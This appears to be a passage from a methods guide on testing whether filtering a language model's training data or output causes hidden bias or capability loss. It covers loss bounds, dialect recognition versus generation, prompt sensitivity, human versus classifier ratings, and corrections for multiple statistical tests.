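A small rise in loss is even harder to interpret than a large one. Welbl and colleagues proved this for filtering at output time, where the model writes a whole document and a classifier accepts or rejects it. If the classifier rejects the document, the model writes another. Suppose that the classifier accepts document *x* with probability *c*(*x*), and that this probability never falls below some small number ε. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that the model writes *x* without the filter, the probability that the filtered system produces it is

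$$p_c(x) = \frac{p(x)\,c(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p(x)\,c(x)$$

*Z* is the average acceptance rate. It is at most 1, so dividing by it can't make the result smaller. Since *c*(*x*) is at least ε, the filtered system gives every document at least ε times its original probability. Taking the negative logarithm and dividing by the document's length in tokens, *n*, gives a limit on the loss per token:

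$$L_{\text{filtered}} \le L_{\text{unfiltered}} - \frac{1}{n}\ln \varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.01 and *n* = 100, the loss can rise by at most 0.046, so perplexity can rise by less than 5%. For documents of 1,000 tokens, the loss can rise by at most 0.005.

Suppose that 10% of the documents a model writes are about women, and that a biased classifier accepts only 1% of those and all of the others. Documents about women would then make up about 0.1% of the accepted documents. The loss on a 100-token text about women would rise by 0.045 per token, which many developers would dismiss as noise.

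The rise in loss is small because the filter adds a penalty only once per document. The filtered system gives a low probability to the words that first reveal the topic but predicts the rest as well as before, and averaging over the whole document spreads that one penalty across all the tokens. Welbl and colleagues studied an output filter that keeps the least toxic of four samples, and it raised the loss on Wikipedia sentences by no more than 0.09 to 0.13 for every gender and ethnic group they tested. The increases would stay small even if the classifier treated every mention of female actors as toxic.

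The proof doesn't directly cover a filter on training data. A filter that discards every document of some kind has an ε of zero, so the formula gives no limit. A filter that lets through a random 1% of such documents has an ε of 0.01, and the limit would hold for a model that learned the filtered corpus perfectly. Real models trained on very little text of one kind predict it worse throughout each document, which is why loss did reveal damage in Welbl and colleagues' filtered models. They recommend treating a large rise in loss as evidence of bias, but not a small rise as evidence of fairness.

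The developer can look for the missing topic directly by having each model write several thousand documents without a prompt and counting how many are about each group. In the invented example, the model trained on unfiltered data would write about 1,000 documents on women out of 10,000, and the model trained on filtered data would write about 11.

### Recognition and generation

A model's ability to recognise a kind of text can differ greatly from its tendency to write it, so the developer has to test both. De Timmerman and colleagues did this with the same models and the same conversations. The models had to detect five grammatical features of African American English (AAE), such as the missing verb in "she fun", in five-turn excerpts, and to write the next turn. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, was the best detector and reached an F1 of up to 0.91. It also used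 the fewest AAE features in its own turns and varied them least. All the models used less AAE than the human speakers.

A developer who tested only detection would have rated the reasoning model highest on dialect and missed how little dialect it wrote. These models had extensive training after pretraining, though, so the result can't show what a pretraining filter does.

The right amount of AAE for a model to use is less clear. De Timmerman and colleagues cite studies in which AAE speakers liked a chatbot less the more AAE features it used, and in which African American users felt alienated by writing tools that imitated the dialect. A model may use little AAE because its developer chose that. Asking it to write AAE would show whether it can, but people who speak the dialect would still need to check the output. Dunlap and McCoy (*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English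 in Large Language Models*, 2026) asked three models to write AAE, compared the results with interviews and tweets, and found that the models repeated stereotypes about African Americans.

### Prompted and fine-tuned tests

Fine-tuning before a test can restore what a filter removed, and prompting can underestimate what a model knows. The developer can test with both methods and vary the number of labelled examples, for example none, four, 100 and 10,000. If the filtered model catches up with the unfiltered one after 100 examples, the filter did little lasting damage for anyone who can fine-tune. If it's still behind after 10,000, the loss is hard to repair.

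Prompted results depend heavily on the prompt. In the AAE detection task, De Timmerman and colleagues first used instructions they had edited by hand, then had each model write its own. With its own instructions, GPT-4.1 mini's recall fell from 0.92 to 0.75 and its precision rose from 0.51 to 0.61, so its F1 rose only from 0.62 to 0.65. The researchers had also told the models that the first attempt produced too many false alarms. They had learned this from the same 100 excerpts used for scoring, so the improved scores are probably slightly too high. In an ablation, the developer should choose several prompts before seeing any results and use the same ones for every model.

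Accuracy on yes-or-no prompts can also be misleading when the classes are unbalanced. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) uses the JigsawToxic dataset, in which only 10.8% of the 119,675 sentences are toxic, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 89% of the time. AUC-ROC avoids this problem because it depends on how the model ranks the texts, not on the threshold for calling a text toxic.

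### Human ratings when the filter would grade itself

If the classifier that filtered the training data also grades the model's output, it will miss the same kinds of text both times. Human ratings can check for this, as in Welbl and colleagues' study. They collected 300 continuations from each model and had at least three raters, from a pool of 49, judge each one. The raters took the prompt into account but judged only the model's words. High-scoring continuations were too rare in a random sample, so the team oversampled them, then weighted the ratings to reflect how often such text occurred.

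The rank correlation between human ratings and Perspective's scores was 0.49 for the unfiltered model but only 0.30 for the model trained with the strictest Perspective filter. For a separate classifier that wasn't used in the filtering, the correlation fell less, from 0.59 to 0.54. Using Perspective for both filtering and evaluation can't fully explain its drop, because its correlation also fell, to 0.35, when the team filtered the unfiltered model's output with the other classifier. There may be less variation for a classifier to track once toxic output becomes rare. Perspective also made individual errors, such as giving a harmless description of a beer with fennel pollen a score of 0.90.

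Agreement between the human raters was only fair (0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The raters found the instructions unclear about sarcasm, neutral reports of crimes, and text that quotes an insult to object to it. More than 60% also reported at some point that the work affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text did, which is a reason to keep the samples small.

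An automatic score is still useful for comparing large amounts of output if the developer saves all the text and scores it at one time with one version of the classifier. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that rescoring 37 models with a later version of Perspective changed the share of toxic output by only 0.018 on average but produced 24 changes in rank. Since Perspective is closing, the safest choice for new experiments is a classifier that the developer can download and keep.

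### Correcting for many tests

A test set built from discarded text may easily cover 20 skills. If the filter affected none of them and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" loss at the usual 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. De Timmerman and colleagues applied it to five detection comparisons chosen in advance, such as Gemini with and without reasoning, so each had to pass at the 1% level. They gave error bars for individual grammatical features but did not test them for significance, because some appeared in as few as 11 of the 100 excerpts.

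Correcting for multiple tests makes real losses harder to detect. With 20 tests, each must be significant at the 0.25% level, which requires a difference of about 3 standard deviations instead of 2. If a score has a standard deviation of 1 point between training runs, the smallest significant loss between a single pair of runs rises from 2.8 points to 4.3. Using two runs per model lowers it to about 3.0.

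A method that controls the false discovery rate is less strict than Bonferroni, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the losses a developer reports instead of the chance of any false alarm. The developer sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most 0.05 × *k*/*m*, and reports the first *k* losses. Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.020, 0.041 and 0.30. With Bonferroni, the developer reports the first two losses, because only their p-values are below 0.05/5 = 0.01. With the false-discovery method, the developer reports the first three, because 0.020 is below 0.05 × 3/5 = 0.03, while the fourth and fifth p-values are above their thresholds of 0.04 and 0.05.

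A developer can reasonably apply the Bonferroni correction to tests for the few capability losses it predicted before training, and use the false-discovery-rate method to screen the remaining tests.

The p-values themselves should come from paired comparisons, because both models answer the same questions. Gugg and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores every question that both versions got the same result on. If the unfiltered model alone is right on *u* questions and the filtered model alone is right on *v*, the test calculates

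$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|u - v| - 1)^2}{u + v}$$

If *u* is 60 and *v* is 35, the result is 6.1 and the p-value is 0.014. That is significant at the 5% level for a single test, but not for one of five tests under a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold to 1%. The test accounts only for chance in the choice of questions, so the developer still needs repeated training runs to rule out chance differences between runs.

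Corrections for multiple comparisons suit a claim that the filter caused a loss, but not a claim that it caused none, because a stricter significance threshold makes every loss easier to dismiss. To support a claim of no loss, a developer needs a confidence interval for each skill. If the interval for table reading runs from a 6-point loss to a 1-point gain, the experiment hasn't shown that the filter is harmless, however many tests the developer ran.
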